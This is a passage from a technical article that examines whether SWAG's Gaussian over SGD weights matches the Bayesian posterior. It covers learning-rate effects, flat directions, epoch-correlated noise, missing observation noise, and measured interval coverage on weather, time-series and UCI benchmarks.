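| 0.512 | 0.000039 | 0.000039 | equal |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.000039 | 512 times too small |

In the flat direction, SGD's standard deviation is about 23 times too small. (In the sharp one, $\eta A$ equals 1 and the approximation is poor. The exact formula doubles the SGD variance there, so the excess is about 390 times.)

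No other learning rate fixes both ends of the table. Matching the posterior in the flat direction takes a rate of 5.12, at which the weights diverge in the sharp direction. Mandt and colleagues derive the best compromise for $D$ weights,

$$\eta^*=\frac{2B}{N}\cdot\frac{D}{\text{Tr}(C)},$$

where $\text{Tr}(C)$ is the sum of the noise variances. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, from the SGD distribution to the posterior. At this rate the variance ratios of the different directions average 1, which sounds better than it is. For a network with only the sharpest and flattest directions in the table, the best rate is about 0.0001. SGD's variance is then twice too large in the sharp direction and about 50,000 times too small in the flat one. This form of the divergence heavily penalises an approximation that spills outside the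 posterior but is lenient with one that is too narrow, so even the theoretically optimal rate can leave flat directions with far too little spread.

Mandt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, SGD samples from the exact posterior if each axis of the noise has its own learning rate, $2B/(NC_i)$. But this requires the inverse of the full noise covariance matrix, which is impractical for a network with millions of weights. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an older sampling method, instead adds artificial noise of equal strength in all directions. It lowers the learning rate until that noise is much larger than SGD's own, which makes it move very slowly. SWAG neither sets a separate learning rate for each axis nor adds artificial noise.

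### Settling time, momentum and the prior

Deviations also decay slowly along a flat direction. The pull removes a fraction $\eta A$ of any deviation per step, so when $A=0.001$ the weights need about $1/(\eta A)=100{,}000$ steps to lose most of the effect of their starting point. At 391 steps per epoch, that is about 256 epochs, longer than the 140 epochs over which Maddox and colleagues collected weights on CIFAR.

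Even if SGD has settled before the first snapshot, the weights cover only part of their range in this direction over 140 epochs, and the variance of the snapshots around their own average is about 16% of the stationary variance. The snapshot variance is therefore about 3,200 times smaller than the posterior variance, whereas the stationary variance is 512 times smaller. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) describes the same limit for the average of the weights, which stays close to the starting point in directions too flat for the weights to settle within the averaging window.

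These figures ignore momentum and the prior. Momentum with coefficient $\beta$ changes the scale of the stationary distribution but not its shape:

$$V\approx\frac{\eta C}{2(1-\beta)BA}.$$

Maddox and colleagues trained with momentum $\beta=0.9$, which multiplies every variance by ten. In the example, the variance in the flat direction is then 51 times too small instead of 512, while the excess in the sharp direction grows at least tenfold. Momentum also cuts the flat direction's settling time to about 26 epochs, which fits inside the collection phase. Slow settling is therefore a serious problem in this direction only without momentum, but it remains a problem in even flatter directions with or without momentum.

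The prior, applied as weight decay, adds the same amount to the curvature for every batch, so it raises $A$ but not $C$. Both variances then fall by the same factor, and their ratio, which does not depend on $A$, does not change. The prior does limit the posterior variance in directions that the data leave undetermined.

For a given network and dataset, SWAG's spread depends on $\eta/((1-\beta)B)$. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged, while lowering the learning rate alone shrinks it. *UQ-ARMED* ran SWAG for 30 epochs at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, on a network that predicts which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. By the formula, the variance at the lowest rate is a thousandth of that at the highest. As a check, the inputs included five invented variables with no biological meaning. At low learning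 rates, the standard errors were so small that even the invented variables appeared highly significant.

Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate by the likelihood of held-out data. This is a sensible way to tune the spread of the weights for prediction, but we can then no longer claim that the spread follows from Bayes' rule.

### Whether the noise follows the curvature

The equality $C=A$ comes from a standard result in statistics. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels, the variance of the log-likelihood's gradient equals its average curvature, and both equal the Fisher information.

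When a classifier gives a label a probability of 99%, the curvature of the loss with respect to the classifier's log-odds output is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The squared slope is 0.0001 if the label is right and 0.9801 if it is wrong. If such labels are right 99% of the time, the squared slope also averages 0.0099, consistent with the theorem. But a large network often fits all its training labels. The squared slope is then always 0.0001, so the noise is about a hundred times weaker than the curvature, and SGD's variance would be about a hundredth of $\eta/(2B)$ in every direction.

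Huang and colleagues argue that $C$ is close to $A$ near a well-fitted minimum, because the difference between them is proportional to the remaining error. The example shows that their ratio can still move away from 1. Near such a minimum, the curvature is itself proportional to the remaining error and the noise is proportional to the square of that error, so the difference shrinks, but the noise shrinks faster than the curvature.

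Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, raise a more general objection. Since training labels are fixed, a classifier matches them exactly only if it gives every correct label a probability of 1, which takes infinitely large weights. They then measured how noise and curvature are related. The axes do roughly coincide. In a small image classifier, the noise along different Hessian axes had an average correlation of 0.066, against about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise matrix. Within each fully connected layer, the strengths followed a power law,

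$$C_{ii}\propto A_{ii}^{\gamma},\qquad 1\le\gamma\le2.$$

The exponent was near 1 for squared error, the usual loss in regression, and above 1 for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification.

Since the ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's is proportional to $C$, a larger exponent makes the ratio vary more between directions. Between curvatures of 0.001 and 100, it grows by a factor of 100,000 if $\gamma=1$ and about 30 million if $\gamma=1.5$. The idealised example therefore understates the mismatch for classifiers and is probably closer to the truth for regression. Even for regression, Zhang and colleagues point out, noise proportional to the curvature need not equal it. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies $A$ by ten and $C$ by a hundred.

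### Tests on the networks SWAG was built for

Mandt and colleagues checked their theory on small models. In a linear regression on wine quality, the covariance of the SGD weights closely matched the prediction. Maddox and colleagues tested the same theory on deep image classifiers and found that much of it did not hold.

Maddox and colleagues first computed the optimal learning rate for two kinds of network, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, on CIFAR-100. They got values between about 1 and 4, where practitioners use 0.1 or 0.01. They describe the gap as a factor of ten, although by these figures it could be several hundred. Taken literally, this means that SWAG's variance is at most a tenth of the best-matching value. They instead attribute the gap to the formula's use of all $D$ weights. In a network with more weights than the data can determine, they argue, the gradient noise probably acts in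 far fewer than $D$ directions, and using that smaller number would reduce the rate to a usable value. This is plausible, but they did not compute the corrected rate, so the factor of ten can't be used to estimate how narrow SWAG is.

The assumption of constant noise held up better, since the total noise variance $\text{Tr}(C)$ hardly changed during the phase with a constant learning rate. The noise in individual directions could still have changed. The assumption that the noise is Gaussian looks weaker because, according to the 2026 review, SGD noise often has heavy tails, with occasional very large jumps.

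The assumption of a quadratic valley matched the measurements least well. At the end of training, the Hessian of a PreResNet-164 had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in that direction, so nothing pulls the weights back to the centre and they have no stationary distribution around it. The largest eigenvalue is also a problem, because if it refers to the average loss per example, plain SGD should diverge at any learning rate above about 0.0006.

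Maddox and colleagues reply that the fit works in practice, since SWAG's variance along the main directions of its covariance is larger where the posterior is wider. If this holds generally, it is evidence against $C=A$, which would make the variance independent of the posterior's width. But there are at most a few dozen main directions out of millions, and SGD moved a lot along them. Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a randomly chosen direction.

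They also offer a theoretical justification, which rests on a result by Chen and colleagues from 2016. With a suitably decaying learning rate, the covariance estimated from averages over long stretches of the SGD path converges to

$$A^{-1}CA^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this a sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, $C=A$ and the expression reduces to $A^{-1}$, which is the covariance of the Laplace approximation apart from the factor $1/N$. Maddox and colleagues therefore call SWAG a sample-based Laplace approximation.

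The trouble is that SWAG uses the scatter of single snapshots, while the theorem concerns averages. The difference shows up with one weight. The average of $n$ consecutive steps, with $n$ much larger than the settling time, has a variance of about

$$\frac{C}{nBA^2}.$$

Over one epoch, $nB=N$, and with $C=A$ the variance of the average is $1/(NA)$, which equals the posterior variance and does not depend on the learning rate. Under the same assumptions, single snapshots have a variance of $\eta/(2B)$, which is unrelated to the posterior. Mandt and colleagues also conclude that averaging can yield one independent posterior sample per pass through the data. Maddox and colleagues tried estimates based on such averages in SWAG and saw no improvement. One possible reason is that an epoch of 391 steps is far too short to average over a direction that takes 100,000 steps to settle.

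### Flat directions in epoch-based training

The analysis above treats each batch as an independent draw from the training data. In practice, programs shuffle the data and go through all of it before reshuffling, so each example appears exactly once per epoch. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the errors of its batch gradients must add up to about zero, so when one batch pushes the weights too far in one direction, the remaining batches together push them back. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how this affects the spread of the weights.

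With $M$ batches per epoch, there is a crossover curvature

$$A_{\text{cross}}=\frac{3(1-\beta)}{\eta M}.$$

In sharper directions the weights respond within a fraction of an epoch, before the errors have had time to cancel, and the earlier formulas hold. In flatter ones the cancellation takes over, and the variance is approximately

$$V\approx\frac{\eta^2MC}{6(1-\beta)^2B}.$$

The denominator no longer contains the curvature, so if $C$ is proportional to $A$, the SGD variance now falls as a direction gets flatter, while the posterior variance rises. In the earlier example without momentum, the crossover is at 0.77. For $A=0.001$, the SGD variance drops from 0.000039 to about 0.00000005, which is about 1/390,000 of the posterior variance.

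SWAG makes this worse by taking its snapshots at the end of each epoch. The variance in the formula is an average over all steps, and in a flat direction most of it arises mid-epoch, when the errors have accumulated but not yet cancelled. Without momentum, the weights end each epoch almost where they started it, so the snapshots miss nearly all of this movement.

Kühn and Rosenow tested their theory on LeNet, an image classifier with about 137,000 weights. After 100 epochs of training, they tracked its weights for another 20 at a constant learning rate, along the 5,000 sharpest axes of the Hessian. Below the crossover, the variance of the weights grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. Above it, the variance was roughly constant, which matches the older theory. They report similar results for a more modern residual network.

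An earlier experiment had found an even stronger effect. Feng and Tu, in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), followed the weights along their principal components, the directions in which they moved most, and measured how wide the valley was in each. The weights varied least where the valley was widest, at every batch size and learning rate tried. Physicists would expect the opposite of a particle in thermal equilibrium. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) gives the relation as

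$$V\propto F^{-4},$$

where $F$ is the distance between the two points at which the loss reaches $e$ (about 2.7) times its minimum. In a quadratic valley $F^2$ is proportional to $1/A$, so SGD's variance would grow as $A^2$, while the posterior's falls as $1/A$. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) looks for a first-principles derivation of this inverse relation in the simpler setting of linear networks.

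Kühn and Rosenow attribute part of Feng and Tu's result to the use of principal components, which have artefacts when computed from a short stretch of the path. They used the Hessian's axes for this reason. The two results differ in how steeply the variance falls in flat directions, but neither resembles a posterior.

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its theory, the weights have no stationary distribution along nearly flat directions, and their variance there grows in proportion to the number of steps. Its experiments on image and language models show a clear separation between directions that stay confined and those that spread. However, the theory assumes independently drawn batches, so it omits the cancellation within an epoch. Unbounded growth can also be very slow. With the settings of the example and a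 noise variance $C$ of 0.001, a completely free random walk would need about 26 million steps, or 65,000 epochs, to reach a variance of 0.02.

Some loss minima are flatter than any quadratic. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) proves that SGD's fluctuations around such minima can be larger than the standard theory predicts and are generally not Gaussian. The posterior is not Gaussian there either, so no learning rate would make SWAG's Gaussian match it exactly.

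The weights also drift during real training runs. When Kühn and Rosenow began measuring LeNet, it already classified all its training images correctly, yet its weights kept moving steadily in roughly a straight line for the whole 20 epochs. They subtracted this drift before computing variances. SWAG does not, so its covariance includes the drift as if it were uncertainty. In flat directions, where random fluctuations are small, drift may account for most of SWAG's spread. The amount of drift included depends on how fast the weights are moving and how long SWAG collects them.

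## What sampled weights leave out of a predictive interval

The width of a SWAG interval depends on how far SGD moved the weights and how much those movements change the prediction. The same Gaussian can therefore give a narrow interval for one input and a wide one for another. Even if the Gaussian equals the true posterior, an interval made only from the sampled networks' predictions is too narrow because it leaves out observation noise.

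### From weights to predictions

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's prediction for input $x$, and let the row vector $J(x)$ be its gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the SWA mean. By the same linear approximation as for SWA's snapshots, if the weights have covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\text{Var}_\theta\, f(x;\theta)\approx J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}.$$

The rule is exact for linear functions, and Akhare, Luo and Wang (2024), in *DiffHybrid-UQ*, use it to carry uncertainty through the linear parts of physical equations. For a neural network it is an approximation. With SWAG's covariance it splits into two sums:

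$$J\Sigma J^{\top}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}J_i^2\,(\Sigma_{\text{diag}})_{ii}+\frac{1}{2(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J\hat D_k)^2 .$$

The first sum treats the weights as independent. The second depends on how much each stored deviation $\hat D_k$ would change the prediction.

Suppose the two weights in the earlier worked example are the slope and intercept of a line, $\theta_1x+\theta_2$. Then $J=(x,1)$, and the variance of the prediction is $0.06x^2-0.07x+0.06$. The standard deviation is 0.22 at $x=1$ and 1.1 at $x=5$. The two weights sum to 3 in every snapshot, so every snapshot predicts 3 at $x=1$, and all of SWAG's spread there comes from the diagonal matrix.

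In practice, SWAG users rarely compute $J$. They run each sampled network and take the standard deviation of the predictions, which also captures nonlinear effects. Morimoto, Fukami and colleagues (2021), in *Assessments of epistemic uncertainty using Gaussian stochastic weight averaging for fluid-flow regression*, did this with networks that reconstruct a whole flow from a few sensors. For the flow behind a cylinder, the width of the intervals depended on the learning rate, which hardly affected accuracy. A rate of 0.01 gave a clearly larger standard deviation than 0.005 or 0.001, while the relative error stayed at about 3% to 4%. Drawing 64 or 128 networks instead of 16 made no significant difference.

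### The missing noise term

The law of total variance separates the two reasons why an outcome differs from its prediction:

$$\text{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[\sigma^2(x;\theta)\big]}_{\text{average observation noise}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\big(f(x;\theta)\big)}_{\text{variance across weights}} .$$

Here $\sigma^2(x;\theta)$ is the variance of the outcome when the weights are known. The standard deviation of the sampled networks' predictions estimates only the second term.

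Suppose the observation noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an exact posterior gives predictions with a standard deviation of 0.3, both normally distributed. Outcomes then differ from the average prediction with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+0.09}=1.044$. A "95%" interval from the sampled predictions alone extends $1.96\times0.3=0.588$ to each side and contains about 43% of outcomes. The correct interval extends 2.05 to each side.

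| Standard deviation across weights, relative to noise | Coverage of a "95%" interval from samples alone |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 94% |

Drawing more networks doesn't improve coverage, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.3 standard deviation across weights. More training data makes coverage worse. Quadrupling the data roughly halves that standard deviation, and coverage falls to 23% even though the predictions have improved.

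The spread of the sampled networks' predictions is still a sensible range for the average outcome at $x$, such as the average length of the bus ride.

Noise in this sense can arise even with precise instruments, when the inputs don't determine the output. Another of Morimoto and colleagues' networks estimates the daily maximum temperature across North America from four or eight sensors. Many temperature maps fit the same four readings, and knowing the weights perfectly would not show which map is right. The researchers nevertheless built their intervals from the sampled networks alone. The standard deviation and the error were largest in different regions. Morimoto and colleagues plotted the standard deviation on a scale up to 1.5 and the error on a scale up to 30. Missing noise can't be the whole explanation, because the average prediction was also poor, with a relative error above 50%,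 compared with 20% to 25% before SWAG. They attribute this to a loss surface too rugged for a Gaussian to fit.

### Two ways to add the noise

One solution is to give the network a second output, the variance of the noise, and train both outputs with the negative log-likelihood. Each of the $S$ sampled networks then supplies a prediction $f_s$ and a noise variance $\sigma_s^2$. With $\bar f$ as the average prediction, the total variance is

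$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sigma_s^2+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s-\bar f)^2 .$$

Akhare and colleagues tested this approach on a swinging pendulum, where the network had to learn one of the system's equations. They trained on 20 seconds of noisy data and forecast the next 10. The noise estimate closely matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower sampling method used as the reference. The variance across weights was small during the training period and grew in the forecast, but it differed noticeably from the reference. They suspect the reference was less accurate here, because its samples all started from one minimum, while their own method combined SWAG Gaussians from several training runs. The test therefore supports the noise estimate more than the estimate of weight uncertainty.

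Maddox and colleagues also used networks that output a variance in their regression tests. The nominal 95% intervals from a single SGD network, which has no weight uncertainty, covered about 90% to 96% of outcomes. Good coverage on these tests is therefore weak evidence that SWAG's Gaussian has the right width.

A learned variance can also be too small if the network has overfitted. For a fixed prediction, the negative log-likelihood is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error on the training example, and an overfitted network's training errors are smaller than its errors on new data.

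The other solution is to add a fixed amount of noise after sampling. Mao, Isella and colleagues (2026), in *SIFARI*, do this for images of the sky from radio telescopes. Their network, with 148,098 weights, takes a position in the sky and outputs its brightness. They draw 30 networks with SWAG, compute the standard deviation of the brightness at each position, and combine it with the theoretical thermal noise of the observation:

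$$\sigma_{\text{total}}(x,y)=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{SWAG}}(x,y)^2+\sigma_{\text{th}}^2} .$$

In simulated observations, the SWAG term was usually larger in bright regions. In empty sky it approached zero, and thermal noise made up almost all of the total.

The network's output formula helps explain this pattern. The brightness is $I=s\ln(1+e^z)$, where $s$ is a learned scale and $z$ is the signal from the last layer. In dark regions $z$ is strongly negative, so $I\approx s\,e^z$, and a small change $\delta z$ changes the brightness by about $I\,\delta z$. The spread therefore keeps shrinking as the brightness falls. Without the noise floor, a patch of nearly empty sky could have as high a signal-to-noise ratio as a bright source.

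The floor here compensates for a SWAG spread that is implausibly small in dark regions. This purpose differs from that of the noise term in the law of total variance. Mao and colleagues want to know the true brightness rather than the result of another noisy measurement, so an exact posterior would need no extra term. They write that further work should test how well their uncertainty estimates track the actual errors.

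In ordinary regression, when the noise varies between inputs, a constant floor makes the intervals too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. Leaving weight uncertainty aside, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of the inputs and 1.5 for the rest. A floor equal to the root mean square of the noise, 1.12, gives 95% intervals that contain practically every outcome in the less noisy half but only 86% in the noisier half.

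Stochastic Attention, which Yadav and colleagues compare with SWAG, needs no separate noise term. They set its one parameter so that the samples differ from the ordinary prediction by as much as the held-out data do. Those held-out errors include observation noise, so the fitted spread includes it too. Standard SWAG has no such step, which puts it at a disadvantage when the two are compared on coverage.

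### Directions with too little variance

Even with the correct observation noise, an interval is too narrow if the variance across weights is too small. SGD may already move too little in flat directions, and SWAG's low-rank matrix adds another limit because it covers at most $K$ directions. On average, a random direction in a space of $d$ weights has a fraction $K/d$ of its squared length in any given $K$-dimensional subspace. With $K=20$ and 10 million weights, that fraction is two millionths.

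The diagonal matrix adds only a little variance in each of the other directions. Let $T$ be the sum of the variances of all $d$ weights. The average variance along a random direction is $T/d$, whatever the correlations between weights. If the low-rank matrix spreads its half of $T$ evenly over 20 directions, each gets about $T/40$, which is 250,000 times as much when $d$ is 10 million. The standard deviation of a prediction can therefore differ by a factor of 500, depending on whether its gradient $J$ lies inside or outside the span of those 20 directions.

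This is why Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to have too little variance along random directions. But they found that it has more variance where the posterior is wider, based on plots of the loss surface of a PreResNet-164 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. They computed the main eigenvectors of SWAG's covariance, moved the weights away from the SWA mean along each one, and measured the loss including weight decay, which corresponds to the posterior density. They also plotted the plane through the first and second eigenvectors and the plane through the third and fourth. In both planes, the contours of equal posterior density lined up well with SWAG's Gaussian. Other image classifiers gave similar plots.

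These plots are good evidence that SWAG captures the shape of the posterior in the subspace that SGD explored. But Maddox and colleagues took the directions from SWAG's own covariance, so the plots cannot show variance in directions that SGD never explored.

### Whether the missing directions matter

The sampled weights can lack variance in some direction without harm if moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the prediction. Maddox and colleagues defend SWAG by arguing that SGD moves in the directions where predictions change fastest. They base this on *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018), which found that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies almost entirely in the subspace spanned by the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. This subspace has about as many dimensions as there are classes, so about ten for CIFAR-10,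 and it changed little over hundreds of steps. An indirect measure showed the same concentration in a network fitted to a noisy sine curve, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to classifiers.

However, even if the gradient lies mostly in a few directions, the weights may not travel mostly in those directions. Suppose each SGD step moves the weights 10 units along a sharp direction, reversing every time, and 1 unit along a flat direction, always the same way. The sharp direction accounts for 99% of each step's squared length, but after 100 steps the weights have a net movement of 100 units in the flat direction and zero in the sharp one.

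Real training partly behaves this way. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song et al. (2025) removed the sharpest directions from every update, which discarded most of each update, and training worked just as well. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) report that the concentration of updates in these directions seems to disappear with larger batches, so they regard it as an effect of batch noise. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* also links the sharp directions to changes in the sharpness of the loss rather than to progress in reducing the loss. These findings undermine the claim that the whole training path lies within the sensitive directions, but they don't show that SWAG misses those directions, because its snapshots record both the fluctuations and the slower progress.

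The argument also overlooks how wide the posterior is in flat directions. For squared error with a noise standard deviation of 1, the curvature along a direction $v$ is approximately the average squared reaction of the training predictions:

$$v^{\top}Av\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(J(x_i)\,v\big)^2 .$$

Along an eigenvector with curvature $A_j$, the posterior variance is $1/(NA_j)$ if the prior is weak. On average, that direction therefore adds

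$$A_j\cdot\frac{1}{NA_j}=\frac1N$$

to the variance of a training prediction. The curvature cancels, so a flat direction adds as much as a sharp one: predictions react less to it, but its weights are more uncertain. If the data determine 1,000 directions, a perfect covariance for 20 of them supplies only 2% of the variance and 14% of the standard deviation. SWAG's diagonal matrix adds something to this, so its actual shortfall may be smaller.

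The prior limits the posterior variance in directions that the data barely constrain, and the cancellation no longer holds there. These directions add little uncertainty for inputs that resemble the training data, so the argument that SWAG can ignore them is more convincing for those inputs.

### Inputs far from the training data

The curvature is an average over training inputs. If it is near zero in some direction, moving the weights that way barely changes the predictions on the training inputs, but it may change predictions on other inputs. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and $x_2$ was zero in every training example. The data then contribute no gradient for $\theta_2$, so it stays at its initial value apart from slow shrinkage due to weight decay. Both of SWAG's matrices therefore have almost no variance for $\theta_2$, whereas the posterior keeps the full uncertainty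 of the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the prediction for an input with $x_2=5$ should have a standard deviation of at least 5, and SWAG leaves out nearly all of this.

Belrose and Scherlis found a similar effect in a small handwritten-digit classifier with 4,810 weights. Along about 3,000 directions, a change in the starting weights survived training almost unaltered, which means that training had hardly acted along those directions. Shifting the weights along them had virtually no effect on the predicted probabilities for new digits. For images of white noise, these shifts had about as much effect as shifts along other directions. For digits with inverted colours, their effect was not dramatically smaller than that of other shifts.

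The defence of SWAG therefore holds for inputs that resemble the training data and fails for inputs very unlike it, at least in this network. Belrose and Scherlis did not test SWAG itself, and white noise is an extreme case. Most unfamiliar inputs in practice are more like the training data than white noise is.

*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) makes the same point about flat directions, and Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, use it to detect unreliable predictions. They measure how much of the prediction's gradient lies in flat directions:

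$$\mathcal E_m(x)=\big\|U_m^{\top}J(x)^{\top}\big\| ,$$

where the columns of $U_m$ are the Hessian's eigenvectors, without the $m$ sharpest. In *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025), this score reliably identified inputs for which the data did not determine the prediction, in a test with ten networks fitted to a noisy sine curve. If $m$ is too large, however, the score can miss such inputs. The score could warn a SWAG user that an interval is probably too narrow, but it measures only sensitivity, so it cannot determine how wide the interval should be.

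Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG on unfamiliar images. They trained a classifier on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and measured how well its uncertainty separated those classes from the other five. SWAG scored 3.31 and a single SGD network scored 3.14 (higher is better), so sampling weights added little. In another test, they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and applied it to STL-10, another image dataset. SWAG's expected calibration error rose from 0.009 on CIFAR-10 to 0.102 on STL-10, where SWA's was 0.141. Part of SWAG's increase was unavoidable because STL-10 includes monkeys, a class missing from CIFAR-10.

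For regression, Akhare and colleagues found that the uncertainty of their pendulum forecasts grew as the starting point moved away from the one used in training. They combined several training runs, so some of that growth may come from differences between the runs, and intervals from a single SWAG Gaussian might widen less.

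## Measured coverage of SWAG intervals

In tests, SWAG intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained between 9% and 97% of them. The lowest figures come from Yadav and colleagues, who used SWAG as a baseline for their method, Stochastic Attention, on two large pretrained models and eight small datasets. Other studies found coverage close to the nominal level, and some found the intervals too wide. All the results below are for SWAG fitted to a single training run, with its covariance unscaled.

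### Two pretrained forecasting models

ClimaX is a weather model with 108 million weights. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the geopotential at 500 hectopascals 72 hours ahead. This quantity describes the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up. They drew 19 networks from SWAG and tested them on 17,376 forecasts for 2017 and 2018. They ran the whole procedure, including training, 20 times.

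W1 averaged 0.225 and hardly varied between runs. With only 19 samples, a forecast with no spread and balanced errors scores exactly 0.225, so by this measure SWAG's 19 networks were no better calibrated than 19 copies of one network. The PIT histogram was strongly U-shaped.

On validation data, the nominal 95% intervals contained 8.9% of outcomes. Their mean width was 47 m²/s², while the root-mean-square error was 266 m²/s². If the errors were normally distributed, a 95% interval would need to be about 1,040 m²/s² wide, or 22 times as wide as SWAG's. The intervals also barely changed in unusual weather. For the 10% of June-to-August forecasts with the most extreme pressure patterns, the range from the lowest to the highest sample averaged 35 m²/s², the same as for the whole season.

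The second model, TimesFM, forecasts time series. Yadav and colleagues adapted it to hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, using only the first 10% of the training data, and asked it for the next 96 hours. In the test window that they plot, SWAG's 95% interval contained 13 of the 96 values, or 13.5%. One window is weak evidence, because errors in neighbouring hours tend to go together. But over all 665 windows of this test, SWAG and the four other baselines covered between 4% and 34% of outcomes. (The paper gives only this range, without SWAG's own average.)

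In both models, SWAG's Gaussian covers only a small part of the network. Yadav and colleagues froze the pretrained weights, trained LoRA adapters (small low-rank matrices added to some of the layers), and fitted SWAG to the adapters alone. Based on ClimaX's dimensions, its adapters should have about a million weights, roughly 1% of the model. The intervals leave out uncertainty about the frozen weights.

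The training also differed from SWAG's usual recipe of SGD at a constant learning rate. Yadav and colleagues report using AdamW for ClimaX and Adam for TimesFM, both with cosine-decayed learning rates. Adam-type optimisers divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the formulas for the spread of SGD do not carry over directly. Yadav and colleagues do not state whether they changed the optimiser or learning rate to collect snapshots, how many snapshots they took, how far apart they took them, or how many deviations they kept. Collecting snapshots for ClimaX took 28.6 hours on one graphics processor. If the learning rate was falling during those hours, the snapshots would have moved closer together and the Gaussian would have shrunk.

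Even an exact posterior over the adapters would probably have failed this test, because the intervals contain no observation noise. In the linear approximation, each well-determined weight adds $1/N$ of the noise variance to the predictions, divided among the outputs if there are several. With $p$ weights and $m$ outputs,

$$\frac{\text{variance across weights}}{\text{noise variance}}\approx\frac{p}{Nm}.$$

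If the training examples are hourly, like the test forecasts, there are about 324,000 of them from 1979 to 2015, each with 2,048 grid points. With a million weights, the standard deviation would then be about 4% of the forecast error, and the 95% intervals would contain about 6% of outcomes.

SWAG's standard deviation was between 4% and 5% of the error. Its close agreement with the calculation is partly luck, because the calculation treats neighbouring hours and grid points as independent. A posterior that allowed for their correlation would be wider. With coverage of 8.9%, the intervals are too narrow to be useful as ranges for the weather. But this coverage does not show that SWAG's Gaussian is narrower than the posterior it is meant to approximate, because the ordinary training loss also assumes independence.

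### Eight small datasets

Yadav and colleagues also tested SWAG on eight regression benchmarks from the public UCI repository. They trained a transformer for tabular data from scratch, with no frozen weights. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 20 times (five for Protein) and drew 99 networks for each split. The interval from the 5th to the 95th ordered sample should contain 90% of outcomes. In the table, the error is the root-mean-square error of SWAG's average prediction, divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes.

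| Dataset | SWAG's error | Coverage at nominal 90% | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.059 | 96% | 0.060 |
| Energy | 0.067 | 70% | 0.064 |
| Power Plant | 0.229 | 31% | 0.174 |
| Kin8nm | 0.261 | 61% | 0.096 |
| Concrete | 0.319 | 47% | 0.128 |
| Naval | 0.586 | 79% | 0.064 |
| Protein | 0.621 | 43% | 0.142 |
| Wine | 0.782 | 26% | 0.189 |

Coverage tends to be lower where the error is larger, as expected for intervals without a noise term. On Wine, SWAG's average prediction accounts for only about 39% of the variance in the outcomes, and none of the other methods does much better, so noise probably accounts for much of the remaining variation. If the errors are roughly normal, coverage of 26% means that the standard deviation of the samples is about a fifth of the typical error. An exact posterior would give the same result if the noise were five times as large as the weight uncertainty.

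Naval is the clearest exception. SWAG's average prediction there was about three times worse than that of an ordinary network, which had an error of 0.182. SWAG's intervals still contained 79% of outcomes, so the sampled networks must have disagreed a great deal. Coverage alone would not show that the fit was poor and the intervals were wide.

The methods compared with SWAG also had low coverage on the noisier datasets. On Wine, Monte Carlo dropout covered 24% and Stochastic Attention 36%, even though the researchers had fitted Stochastic Attention's spread to held-out errors and it had reached the widest setting available. SWAG's W1 was significantly worse than Stochastic Attention's on four of the eight datasets and statistically tied on the other four. Because the other methods also had low coverage, neglect of SWAG as a baseline doesn't fully explain the low coverage in this paper, but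 the missing details about SWAG's snapshots make it unclear how well it could have done.

Yadav and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test that required extrapolation. For each of 61 inputs, they trained without the roughly 10% of rows with the highest values of that input, then tested on those rows with 19 samples per prediction. SWAG's W1 averaged 0.230 over the eight datasets. On Energy it was 0.475, the largest value possible with 19 samples, which requires practically every outcome to lie beyond all the samples and on the same side of them. The predictions on Energy had a large bias that their spread did not reflect. The other single-run methods also did badly on this dataset, with values from 0.341 to 0.466.

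### Two studies with coverage near 95%

The original regression test by Maddox and colleagues also used UCI datasets, but its results were very different. SWAG's nominal 95% intervals, which include the noise variance that the networks output, covered between 89.8% and 96.7% of outcomes, depending on the dataset.

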